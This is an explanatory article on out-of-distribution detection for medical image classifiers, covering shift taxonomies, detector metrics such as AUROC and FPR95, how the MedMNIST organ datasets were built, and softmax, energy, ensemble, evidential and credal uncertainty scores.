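# Out-of-distribution detection across organ imaging datasets and its reliability for clinical use

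## What it means for a scan to be out of distribution

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model, usually a scan in medical imaging, differs from the model's training data. For example, a model that sorts small CT images into 11 organ classes, such as liver, spleen, pancreas and bladder, might receive a chest X-ray by mistake. The model has no class for "none of these". It computes a probability for each of the 11 organs, with the probabilities adding up to one, and outputs the organ with the largest probability, whatever the image shows.

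Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) tested this mismatch in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*. They trained a model on CT slices of 11 organ classes, then gave it chest X-rays, microscope images of tissue and photographs of skin to see whether a separate score could identify these as out of distribution.

A model of this kind is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, and the training distribution is the wider population from which those examples came, here something like "CT slices of these 11 organs, from these scanners, cropped and resized in this way". A scan from that population is in-distribution (ID), and a scan from a different source or of a different kind is out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each scan an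 OOD score, which is higher for less familiar scans. It then compares the score with a threshold. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, write the rule as G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ and G(x) = 0 otherwise, where s(x) is the score of scan x and τ is the threshold. If the output is 1, the scan is flagged and sent to a human, and nobody acts on the classifier's organ label.

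Flagging scans when the classifier's top probability is low sometimes works, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this method would have missed such inputs, using a model that identifies instruments in video of gallbladder operations. When the model predicted "grasper" on familiar frames, its mean probability was 79.07%. On frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, where the instruments were new to the model, the mean probability of its "grasper" predictions rose to 94.04%.

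### Ways for a scan to be unfamiliar

Researchers usually sort the differences into two kinds. Covariate shift changes how the images look but not which classes they belong to. For example, a different CT scanner at a second hospital may produce grainier liver images. Semantic shift introduces a class that was absent from training, such as the stomach when it is not among the model's 11 classes, or a disease that nobody labelled. The model may well classify an image correctly under covariate shift, but it cannot do so under semantic shift because the correct class is not one of its options.

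Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers in general, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging them, because some covariate shifts make the task impossible even though the label stays the same, and because privacy rules and the difficulty of acquiring scans often keep developers from covering every artefact in training. Gutbrod and colleagues also want detectors to tell covariate-shifted scans from familiar ones. Flagging shifted scans looks safer for a clinic, at least until someone has shown that the model works on scans from a new scanner.

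Neither camp can say exactly where the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data lies. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear whether the photographs are already OOD after the first step, when the classifier is still right about 80% of the time. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with head CT in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*. Their detector separated scans with heavy added noise from clean ones almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when the noise was slight. Graham and colleagues describe being OOD as a continuum.

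The terms near-OOD and far-OOD roughly divide that continuum. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data and far-OOD images plainly do not, but papers define the terms differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD data differ in appearance as well. For Graham and colleagues, near-OOD means the intended kind of scan with an artefact or corruption, while far-OOD means the wrong organ or the wrong modality (the imaging technique, such as CT or MRI). Lotfi and colleagues class chest X-rays as near-OOD for their CT organ model, although Graham and colleagues' head-CT definition would make them far-OOD. Lotfi and colleagues' detector easily distinguished these X-rays from organ CTs. In one of the two chest X-ray datasets, a random X-ray scored as less familiar than a random organ CT about 99 times in 100. A claim of good near-OOD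 performance therefore means little unless the reader knows which images were counted as near.

In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) set out an older scheme based on what might go wrong in a hospital. It has three use cases, with a frontal chest X-ray model as the running example. In the first, the detector should reject images unrelated to the task, from cat pictures to a wrist X-ray. In the second, it should reject badly prepared images, such as blurred ones, ones with poor contrast, or a side view sent to a model that learned frontal views. In the third, it should reject correctly taken images of conditions missing from the training data. To test the third case, they trained on ten chest findings and kept back four others, including lung nodules and pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung).

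Many of their detectors coped adequately with the first two use cases on chest X-rays. On the third, unseen diseases, no method was significantly more accurate than random guessing across all repeated trials, for either frontal or side-view X-rays. Those methods date from 2020, but Hong and colleagues still identified unseen diseases as a weakness in their survey four years later. The reason they give is that a new object in a photograph is usually in one place, whereas disease may appear as scattered, subtle changes that even humans struggle to tell apart.

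Hong and colleagues also argue that the distinction between covariate and semantic shift breaks down in medicine. For example, a model trained on chest X-rays to tell lung opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) might be given two unfamiliar images from a patient with lung opacity, a chest X-ray with poor contrast and a slice from a chest CT. The correct label is the same for both, so the two-way scheme calls both covariate shift. But the model has a fair chance of classifying the X-ray correctly, because the image keeps many of the features the model learned, and almost no chance with the CT slice, which is produced by a different imaging principle.

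So they add a third type, contextual shift, for inputs with the wrong modality or the wrong part of the body, and they would reject such inputs outright. Their full scheme assigns seven factors to the three types:

| Type of shift | What differs from the training scans |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Modality; area of the body |
| Semantic | Class of the target, such as a new disease |
| Covariate | Imaging view; image quality; acquisition protocol and pre-processing; patient group |

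By this table, the chest X-ray sent to the CT organ model is a contextual shift. A coronal (front-facing) slice sent to a model trained on axial (horizontal) slices is a covariate shift, because only the view has changed.

Gutbrod and colleagues object that the scheme has no place for some semantic shifts, such as tumour cells from another species. They keep the older names but also count a dataset as near-OOD if its context differs enough to make the classifier unreliable. They therefore class CT scans of the patients in their brain MRI dataset as near-OOD. A scan in the wrong modality is thus a contextual shift in one paper, near-OOD in a second and far-OOD in a third.

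### Scoring a detector on ten scans

A small invented example shows how a detector's performance is measured. The organ classifier receives ten scans. Scans 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 come from the hospital that supplied the training data and are familiar, while the other five are unfamiliar.

| Scan | Content | Source | OOD score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liver, CT | Training hospital | 0.05 | Right |
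| 2 | Spleen, CT | Training hospital | 0.10 | Right |
| 3 | Liver, CT | Another hospital | 0.20 | Right |
| 4 | Kidney, CT | Training hospital | 0.30 | Wrong |
| 5 | Pancreas, CT | Training hospital | 0.40 | Right |
| 6 | Bladder, CT | Training hospital | 0.55 | Right |
| 7 | Spleen, CT | Another hospital | 0.60 | Wrong |
| 8 | Kidney, CT | Another hospital | 0.75 | Right |
| 9 | Whole chest, X-ray | Another hospital | 0.85 | Wrong |
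| 10 | Skin, photograph | Another hospital | 0.95 | Wrong |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags scans 6 to 10. The catch rate, which is the share of unfamiliar scans flagged, is 80% because the detector flags four of the five and misses scan 3. The false alarm rate, which is the share of familiar scans flagged, is 20% because it flags one of the five, scan 6. As the threshold rises, each rate either falls or stays the same.

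To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes the AUROC as the probability that a random OOD example gets a higher OOD score than a random ID example, so a detector with no information scores 50%. In the example, the five unfamiliar and five familiar scans form 25 pairs. Scan 3 scores higher than two familiar scans, and the other four unfamiliar scans each score higher than all five, which gives 2 + 20 = 22 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 88%. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, and it stays the same whether unfamiliar scans are half of what a clinic sees or one in a thousand.

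Another common measure, FPR95, is easy to misread because papers disagree on which group of scans is "positive". It is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, meaning the error rate on one group when the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly. With five scans in each group, reaching 95% requires classifying all five correctly, and the two readings give the following results.

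- If OOD is positive, the detector must catch every unfamiliar scan, including scan 3. The threshold has to drop just below 0.20, and familiar scans 4, 5 and 6 all set off false alarms. FPR95 is three in five, or 60%.
- If ID is positive, the detector must leave every familiar scan alone, including scan 6. The threshold rises to 0.55, and of the unfamiliar scans only scan 3 gets through. FPR95 is one in five, or 20%.

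Both numbers describe the same detector and the same ten scores. For a clinic, the first represents needless interruptions and the second represents OOD scans that the detector missed. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive, as do Lotfi and colleagues. The general benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complain that studies cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so.

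Even a careful medical benchmark can define its metrics unclearly. Gutbrod and colleagues state that OOD is their positive class, then define FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data are classified correctly. Taken literally, this would make FPR95 5% for every detector, yet their averages range from about 12% to 93%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping the positive class and reversing the score leaves its value unchanged.

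### Another source, another class or a wrong answer

So far the example has counted a scan as unfamiliar if it came from somewhere else. It is at least as natural to ask whether the scan shows a class the model does not know, or whether the model will be wrong about it. Checking for wrong answers, whatever the source of the scan, is called failure detection. The same ten scores, with the threshold still at 0.50, perform differently on each question.

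| Question | Scans for which the answer is yes | Caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it from another source? | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 88% |
| Does it show an unknown class? | 9, 10 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 100% |
| Is the model wrong? | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 83% |

Scans 4 and 8 cause most of the difficulty. Scan 8 comes from another hospital, but the classifier gets it right, so flagging it is a success by the first question and a waste of a radiologist's time by the third. The classifier gets scan 4 wrong even though the scan is thoroughly familiar, so a perfect detector of foreign scans would not flag it.

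Guérin and colleagues base their case against OOD detection on these two mismatches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs outside that scope, wherever they come from. Researchers can measure this directly by running the model on labelled test sets, so they have little need of a proxy. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, takes the same view and calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors. The argument is strong for covariate shift but weaker for unknown classes, because the model is wrong on every such scan and detecting the scan therefore also detects the error.

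The usual scores do not measure any of these three things directly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that one family of scores measures how undecided the classifier is among the labels it knows, and another how far the classifier's internal representation of the scan is from those of the training images. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently group an airplane with the cats, because its training never required it to learn what makes an airplane different.

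The right test for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector depends on what it is used for. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that the detectors best at spotting fetal ultrasound images from other sites were not the best at identifying when the diagnostic model should withhold its answer. They suggest judging a system that monitors incoming data for changes by how well it detects OOD scans, and a system that refers doubtful cases to clinicians by the model's accuracy on the remaining cases.

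## How the organ classification datasets were made and how they differ

The organ classifier in the examples so far has the same 11 classes as three public datasets, OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST. The letters A, C and S stand for axial, coronal and sagittal (seen from the side). All three datasets belong to MedMNIST, a collection of biomedical image datasets in one small, uniform format. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe in *MedMNIST v2* how they built the three from a single set of CT scans.

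### From liver-tumour scans to 28 × 28 images

The scans come from the Liver Tumor Segmentation Benchmark (LiTS), a public collection for testing software that outlines liver tumours. Seven hospitals and research institutions in Germany, the Netherlands, France, Canada and Israel contributed to LiTS, using a mix of scanners and protocols, so the organ images already contain some variation between hospitals. Researchers cannot easily use this variation because the MedMNIST files contain only images and class labels, not the hospital or scanner. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues provide a separate file in their code repository, *MedMNIST*, that links each image to its source image. Someone who knew where each LiTS scan came from could in principle use this file to regroup the images by hospital.

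LiTS marks only the liver and its tumours. For the other organs, Yang and colleagues used 3D bounding boxes that researchers in a second study had drawn around 11 organs in the scans. These were the bladder, heart, liver, pancreas and spleen, plus the left and right kidneys, lungs and femoral heads (the ball at the top of each thigh bone).

CT scanners measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. To convert these values to shades of grey, Yang and colleagues applied an abdominal window, which spreads the available greys over the range of soft tissue. A typical abdominal window runs from roughly −160 to 240 units, with lower values shown as black and higher values as white. The team then cropped 2D slices from the middle of each box in each of the three planes and resized every crop to 28 × 28 pixels.

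Each box must have supplied many slices in each plane, although the paper's phrase "center slices" sounds like one per organ and plane. OrganMNIST3D, a companion dataset with one 3D image per box, has 972 training images from the same scans, while OrganAMNIST has more than 34,000. On average, each boxed organ supplied about 36 axial, 13 coronal and 14 sagittal images. Neighbouring slices of one liver look much alike, so a test contains fewer independent cases than images.

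Yang and colleagues put 115 scans in the training set, 16 in the validation set (for tuning the model) and 70 in the test set. These are the current image counts, as Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, list them, with the number of images missing relative to the 2023 paper:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Total | Removed since the 2023 paper |
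|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 34,561 | 6,491 | 17,778 | 58,830 | 20 (all training) |
| OrganCMNIST | 12,975 | 2,392 | 8,216 | 23,583 | 77 (25 training, 52 test) |
| OrganSMNIST | 13,932 | 2,452 | 8,827 | 25,211 | 10 (8 training, 2 test) |

According to the changelog of the official data release, *[MedMNIST+] 18x Standardized Datasets for 2D and 3D Biomedical Image Classification* (2024), the difference arose because version 2.2 removed blank images that had been included by mistake. There were too few of them to affect accuracy much, but they matter more for OOD detection. A good detector should flag a blank image, and any experiment that used the old coronal test set as its in-distribution data would have counted each of those flags as a false alarm. A paper that reports 8,268 coronal test images used the old files.

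### What the small crops leave out

A tight crop removes most of what surrounds the organ and its position in the body. It also removes size, because a bladder and a liver both fill the same 28 × 28 square. The abdominal window turns most of the lungs' inner structure black, because lungs are mostly air, and removes detail from dense bone, which appears white.

A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, whereas a full CT slice usually has 512 × 512, or about 262,000. If a liver 20 cm across spans the image, each pixel covers about 7 mm, so a 5 mm tumour is smaller than one pixel. The low resolution also removes fine texture, which is one of the ways images from different scanners and settings differ. The 28-pixel images are therefore convenient for comparing algorithms but poorly suited to studying how a detector responds to a new scanner. The official release carries a notice that the data are not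 for clinical use.

In January 2024 the MedMNIST team released MedMNIST+, which adds versions at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 224 × 224 pixels. The largest images have 64 times as many pixels as the originals. The added resolution restores detail within the organ crop, but the images still exclude the rest of the body.

Doerrich and colleagues trained ten models at all four sizes, with three random seeds each. The table shows the mean test accuracy of one model, ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, when they trained all of its layers.

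| Dataset | 28 × 28 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 92.0% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| OrganCMNIST | 90.5% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| OrganSMNIST | 76.2% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the step to 64 pixels, and the last step brings none. Doerrich and colleagues found that gains leveled off at around 128 pixels across the 12 MedMNIST datasets of 2D images. For the organs, one likely reason is that the larger images contain little new information. A kidney 6 cm wide covers only about 80 pixels in a typical CT slice, so enlarging its crop to 224 pixels mostly interpolates between existing values.

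These figures measure organ classification on familiar scans. An OOD detector might still benefit from the larger images, because texture that doesn't help identify a liver could show that a scan came from an unfamiliar scanner.

The sagittal model is far less accurate than the other two, and at the smallest size it trails the axial model by about 16 percentage points. Much of this gap is probably due to the labels, because six of the 11 classes are left and right versions of the same organ. In an axial or coronal slice, a left kidney is roughly the mirror image of a right one, and a model can learn the difference. A sagittal slice shows the body from the side, so the two kidneys look nearly the same, and the crop has removed most of the surroundings that would distinguish them.

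### Three views of the same patients

Yang and colleagues state that the three organ datasets differ only in view. All three use the same 11 labels, and their test sets come from the same 70 scans. If a researcher trains a model on OrganAMNIST and uses OrganCMNIST as the OOD dataset, the detector has to separate two sets of images of the same organs in the same people.

CT scanners usually record a stack of axial slices, and the slices are often farther apart than the pixels within each slice. Coronal and sagittal images cut across the stack, so they can look coarser in one direction. A detector that separates axial from coronal images may be responding to this coarseness as well as to the anatomy.

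Using these datasets, Ozkan and Boix (2024) found in *Multi-domain improves classification in out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios* that how well a model performs on an unfamiliar view depends on its training. They grouped the images into 33 combinations of 11 organs and 3 views. For each combination in turn, they withheld a share of its images from training and validation, ranging from none to 100% in seven steps, then measured accuracy on its test images.

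The study compared two kinds of model based on ResNet-18: a single-view model trained on one view and a multi-view model trained on all three. Both identified the organ from one image at a time. Suppose all coronal liver images are withheld from training. The coronal model's training data then contains no livers, so the test images are a semantic shift. The multi-view model has still been trained on many liver images from the other two views, so for that model the same test images are a covariate shift.

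As Ozkan and Boix withheld more images, both kinds of model became less accurate on the withheld combinations, and the gap between the models became pronounced above 75%. At 100%, the single-view models could not recognise the missing organ, because "liver" had never been a correct answer during their training. The multi-view models still recognised some of the withheld images, using what they had learned about the organ from the other two views.

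Ozkan and Boix report the organ results in plots and words, so exact accuracies are hard to determine. Their earlier preprint, *Multi-domain improves out-of-distribution and data-limited scenarios for medical image analysis* (Ozkan and Boix, 2023), allows a rough estimate. For each view, it plots the multi-view model's advantage over the single-view model on withheld combinations, on a scale from 0 to 70 percentage points. A single-view model should score about zero on an organ it has never seen, so the advantage at 100% withheld equals the multi-view model's accuracy. That accuracy was therefore probably no higher than about 70%, well below ResNet-18's accuracy on familiar axial and coronal images.

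On the combinations that stayed in training, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Axial liver images are the most numerous, so Ozkan and Boix checked whether the uneven numbers explained this by repeating the comparison with 600 training images for every combination. The two kinds of model were still about equally accurate. Ozkan and Boix used the older files, which include about 100 blank images among nearly 108,000, but so few blanks could hardly have changed the outcome.

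The organ experiment does not include a model trained on a single view and tested on all the organs in another view, a case that matters for OOD detection. Ozkan and Boix ran a version of this test with PolyMNIST, a toy dataset of handwritten digits on five kinds of background. They trained a model on a single background and withheld half of its images of the digit 2. Accuracy on the other nine digits was 94% on the familiar background and 77% on the other four. Organs may behave differently, since the multi-view approach helped less with medical images than with digits. Ozkan and Boix attribute this to the digit being a more obvious common feature than an organ seen from several directions.

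Another dataset covers nine body parts in six kinds of image, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and ordinary X-ray. A model trained on all six kinds was about 8% more accurate than models trained on a single kind, however much of a combination of body part and image kind was withheld.

Ozkan and Boix use "OOD accuracy" to mean how often a model correctly names the organ in a combination of organ and view withheld from training. They did not compute OOD scores or flag any images, but their result bears on what a detector should flag. Flagging every coronal liver would be right for the coronal model that has never seen a liver, but it would discard some correct answers from the multi-view model.

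### The datasets that researchers pair with them

Researchers often take the unfamiliar images from elsewhere in MedMNIST, where everything is already the same size. Yang and colleagues describe six datasets that commonly play this part:

- ChestMNIST has 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels cover 14 diseases, which software extracted from text, and one image can have several.
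- PneumoniaMNIST has 5,856 chest X-rays of children, labelled as pneumonia or normal.
- PathMNIST has 107,180 microscope images of stained tissue from colorectal cancer slides, in nine tissue types.
- DermaMNIST has 10,015 close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions, covering seven diseases.
- RetinaMNIST has 1,600 photographs of the back of the eye, graded on a five-level scale for damage from diabetes.
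- BloodMNIST has 17,092 microscope images of single blood cells, in eight types, from people without infection, cancer or blood disease.

The next table compares each dataset with OrganAMNIST.

| Compared with OrganAMNIST | Classes | View | Modality | Patients | Source | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganCMNIST | Same | Differs (coronal) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| OrganSMNIST | Same | Differs (sagittal) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
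| ChestMNIST | Differ | Differs (frontal) | Differs (X-ray) | Differ | Differs | Same |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Differ | Differs (chest) | Differs (X-ray) | Differ (children) | Differs | Same |
| PathMNIST | Differ | Differs (tissue patch) | Differs (microscope) | Differ | Differs | Differs |
| DermaMNIST | Differ | Differs (skin surface) | Differs (photograph) | Differ | Differs | Differs |
| RetinaMNIST | Differ | Differs (back of the eye) | Differs (photograph) | Differ | Differs | Differs |
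| BloodMNIST | Differ | Differs (single cell) | Differs (microscope) | Differ | Differs | Differs |

Only the view changes in pairs with the other organ datasets, but at least five things change at once in the remaining pairs, so a high AUROC cannot show which of them the detector picked up. In the last four rows, colour alone is enough to tell the datasets apart. Standard image networks take red, green and blue values as input, so researchers usually copy a grey image into all three channels. A rule that flags any image whose channels differ would then separate OrganAMNIST from DermaMNIST almost perfectly, without any information about anatomy. Converting the colour images to grey first removes that shortcut, although a skin lesion and a CT slice of a spleen would still differ in many other ways.

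The two X-ray datasets are a fairer test because they are also greyscale. None of their labels match an organ class, but a chest X-ray shows the heart and both lungs, which are all classes in OrganAMNIST. Whether this counts as class overlap depends on whether overlap is defined by the labels or by the anatomy in the image.

None of these pairs isolates either of the two changes that a hospital is most likely to care about. The first is a new organ or disease in an otherwise ordinary CT scan. Researchers can create this case by removing an organ from the training data, as Ozkan and Boix did. The second is the same organ in the same view at a different hospital. The organ datasets are little help in testing this change without a record of which hospital supplied each scan.

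PathMNIST's 7,180 test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images. This causes a problem when PathMNIST serves as the in-distribution dataset. A detector that flags the test images because they come from another site is scored as raising false alarms.

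## How an uncertainty score is computed

Several of the organ experiments use ResNet-18, a network that processes an image in five stages. Each stage turns its input into a new set of numbers, called features, and a last layer turns the final features into one number per class, called a logit. An organ model with 11 classes therefore produces 11 logits for each scan. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

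p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes.

An OOD score, which many papers call an uncertainty score, can come from the logits or probabilities of a single model run, from the disagreement among several runs, or from the model's features. None of these methods requires the correct label, which a clinic does not have when a new scan arrives.

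### Scores from a single output

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability. Suppose a model with three classes, liver, spleen and kidney, gives a scan the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The OOD score is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, a low value that suggests the scan resembles the training data.

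Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely. The example scan has an entropy of 0.27, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Scans with the same top probability can have different entropies. For example, the entropy is 0.69 for probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.04 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

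Both scores share a weakness, which is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A second scan with logits (8, 5, 4) gets exactly the same probabilities as the first, with a top probability of 0.936, although every logit is larger by 4. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The first scan has an energy of about −4.07 and the second about −8.07. Higher energy means a less familiar scan, so the first scan now has the higher OOD score. The idea is that a familiar scan should produce a large logit for at least one class, while an unfamiliar one should produce only small logits.

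Ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar scans get larger logits, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4). Familiar scans often do get larger logits, but an unfamiliar scan can also get them if its contrast or texture activates the features strongly. Some later scores try to limit this effect. For example, ReAct, which Lotfi and colleagues include in their comparison, caps unusually high features before the last layer. With a cap of 2, the features (0.5, 1, 9) become (0.5, 1, 2), so a single extreme value can no longer dominate the logits.

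Another common adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and the top probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of uncertainty scores when there are two classes but can change it when there are 11, although *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) states that the ranking stays the same.

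Suppose scan A's top logit exceeds one other logit by 1.5 and the rest by a very wide margin, while scan B's top logit exceeds all ten others by 4. At temperature T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.82 for A and 0.85 for B, so A looks less familiar. At T = 2, they are 0.68 and 0.42, so B looks less familiar. Changing T never changes the predicted organ, but it can change which scan a detector flags.

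### Scores from several outputs

Monte Carlo dropout is a computationally light way to check whether a slightly different model would have given another answer, which can't be determined from a single output. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, mainly to stop the network from memorising its training images. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each run on the same scan uses a different subset of units, so the outputs vary.

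*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) applied this to photographs of the back of the eye. The networks estimated the probability of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The mean over repeated runs was the prediction, and the standard deviation was the uncertainty. For one diseased eye, every run gave a probability of 1.0, so the standard deviation was zero. A healthy eye was correctly classified as healthy, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. A third image was wrongly classified as diseased, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

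A deep ensemble gets its variation from separate networks. Ray, for instance, trained five copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting points. Ensembles usually vary more than dropout runs, but training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

With either method, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

H(mean of the outputs) = mean of the outputs' entropies + mutual information

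The average entropy measures how undecided the individual outputs are, and the mutual information measures how much they disagree. Here are three cases with two members and two classes:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

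In the first two rows the averaged output is 0.5/0.5, so total entropy is the same for both, but mutual information differs. A sagittal kidney crop would probably produce the second row, because the image contains too little information to separate left from right. *probly*, a software package and benchmark for such methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), calls this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if the model were perfect. The disagreement in the first row is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. OOD detection normally uses the epistemic part, on the assumption that the members will disagree on unfamiliar scans.

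The last row shows how that assumption can fail. Members trained on the same scans can make the same confident mistake, which makes their mutual information zero. The risk is greater when the members share most of their parts. In Ray's dropout model, the only dropout layer comes just before the final classification, so all 20 runs use the same features. If those features miss whatever is unusual about a scan, none of the runs can detect it.

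The results depend on the task. Hofman and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and found that a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single model on far-OOD images. Leibig and colleagues found that how sensitive dropout uncertainty was to unfamiliar images depended on the network's task.

### Evidential and credal methods

Evidential deep learning aims to get an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from one run of one network. In place of softmax probabilities, the network outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class, called evidence. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, give the standard recipe, in which K is the number of classes:

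α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ_k α_k, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The uncertainty u is the OOD score. If the 11-class organ model outputs no evidence for any organ, S = 11 and u = 1. With 99 units of evidence for "liver" and none for the rest, S = 110, the probability of liver is 0.91 and u = 0.1. But 9 units for each of the 11 organs also gives u = 0.1, even though each organ has a probability of 1/11. The score therefore depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on how it is divided among the organs.

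Tang and colleagues argue that standard evidential training inflates the amount of evidence a network produces. The training loss combines an expected squared error with a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, but not for the correct one. If the network raises its evidence for a liver from 99 to 989, the squared error falls from about 0.011 to about 0.0001 and the uncertainty score u drops from 0.1 to 0.011. The network can keep lowering its loss by making its features and weights larger. It may then also produce a lot of evidence for an image unlike anything in training.

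Tang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise evidence for every class, including the correct one, and to replace the last layer with one that measures only the angle between the image's features and a learned reference direction for each class. The length of the feature vector then has no effect, and the evidence has an upper limit. They tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on BloodMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of blood cells. The unfamiliar images were organ CT crops, TissueMNIST (greyscale microscope images of kidney cells) and PathMNIST.

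| Method | Accuracy on blood cells | AUROC, organ crops | AUROC, TissueMNIST | AUROC, PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 80.2% | 30.4% | 55.5% | 45.1% |
| Ensemble of five | 90.2% | 51.3% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Standard evidential | 82.7% | 15.3% | 43.0% | 31.3% |
| New evidential method | 89.7% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

An AUROC of 15.3% is far worse than guessing. The standard evidential model scored a random organ crop as more familiar than a random blood cell about 85 times in 100. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 84.7%, but a developer could not know in advance to reverse it. When trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the same method had an AUROC of 80.4% on pictures of house numbers without reversal.

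The new method is a large improvement, but 77.5% is still poor for this pair, which colour alone would separate almost perfectly. The softmax and standard evidential networks were also much less accurate on blood cells than the ensemble and the new method, so weaker training may explain some of the gap.

All the methods did worse here than on CIFAR-10, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because medical images produce larger features. In their comparison, the features of one blood cell image and one tissue image did have more extreme values than those of one photograph, but three images are weak evidence for a claim about medical imaging in general. The problem also occurs outside medicine, since evidential models were among the worst at detecting far-OOD photographs in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark.

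Credal methods express uncertainty as a set of plausible probability distributions, called a credal set. In the simplest version, each class has a lower and an upper probability. Suppose several networks assign a scan probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 for liver, and spleen is the only alternative. The probability of spleen then lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The average width of the two intervals, 0.2, can serve as the OOD score. A common alternative is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, here 0.611 − 0.325 = 0.286.

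The two measures can give very different results. If the interval for liver shifts to 0.4–0.6, its width stays at 0.2 but the entropy gap shrinks to 0.020. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this criticism of the entropy gap in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* and report results with both measures for their CIFAR-10 models.

Most credal methods build the credal set from an ensemble, often of ten networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) needs only one trained network. It finds how far the logits can shift before the model fits the training data noticeably worse, and it turns that range into probability intervals. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble methods had slightly higher AUROCs but took much longer to train.

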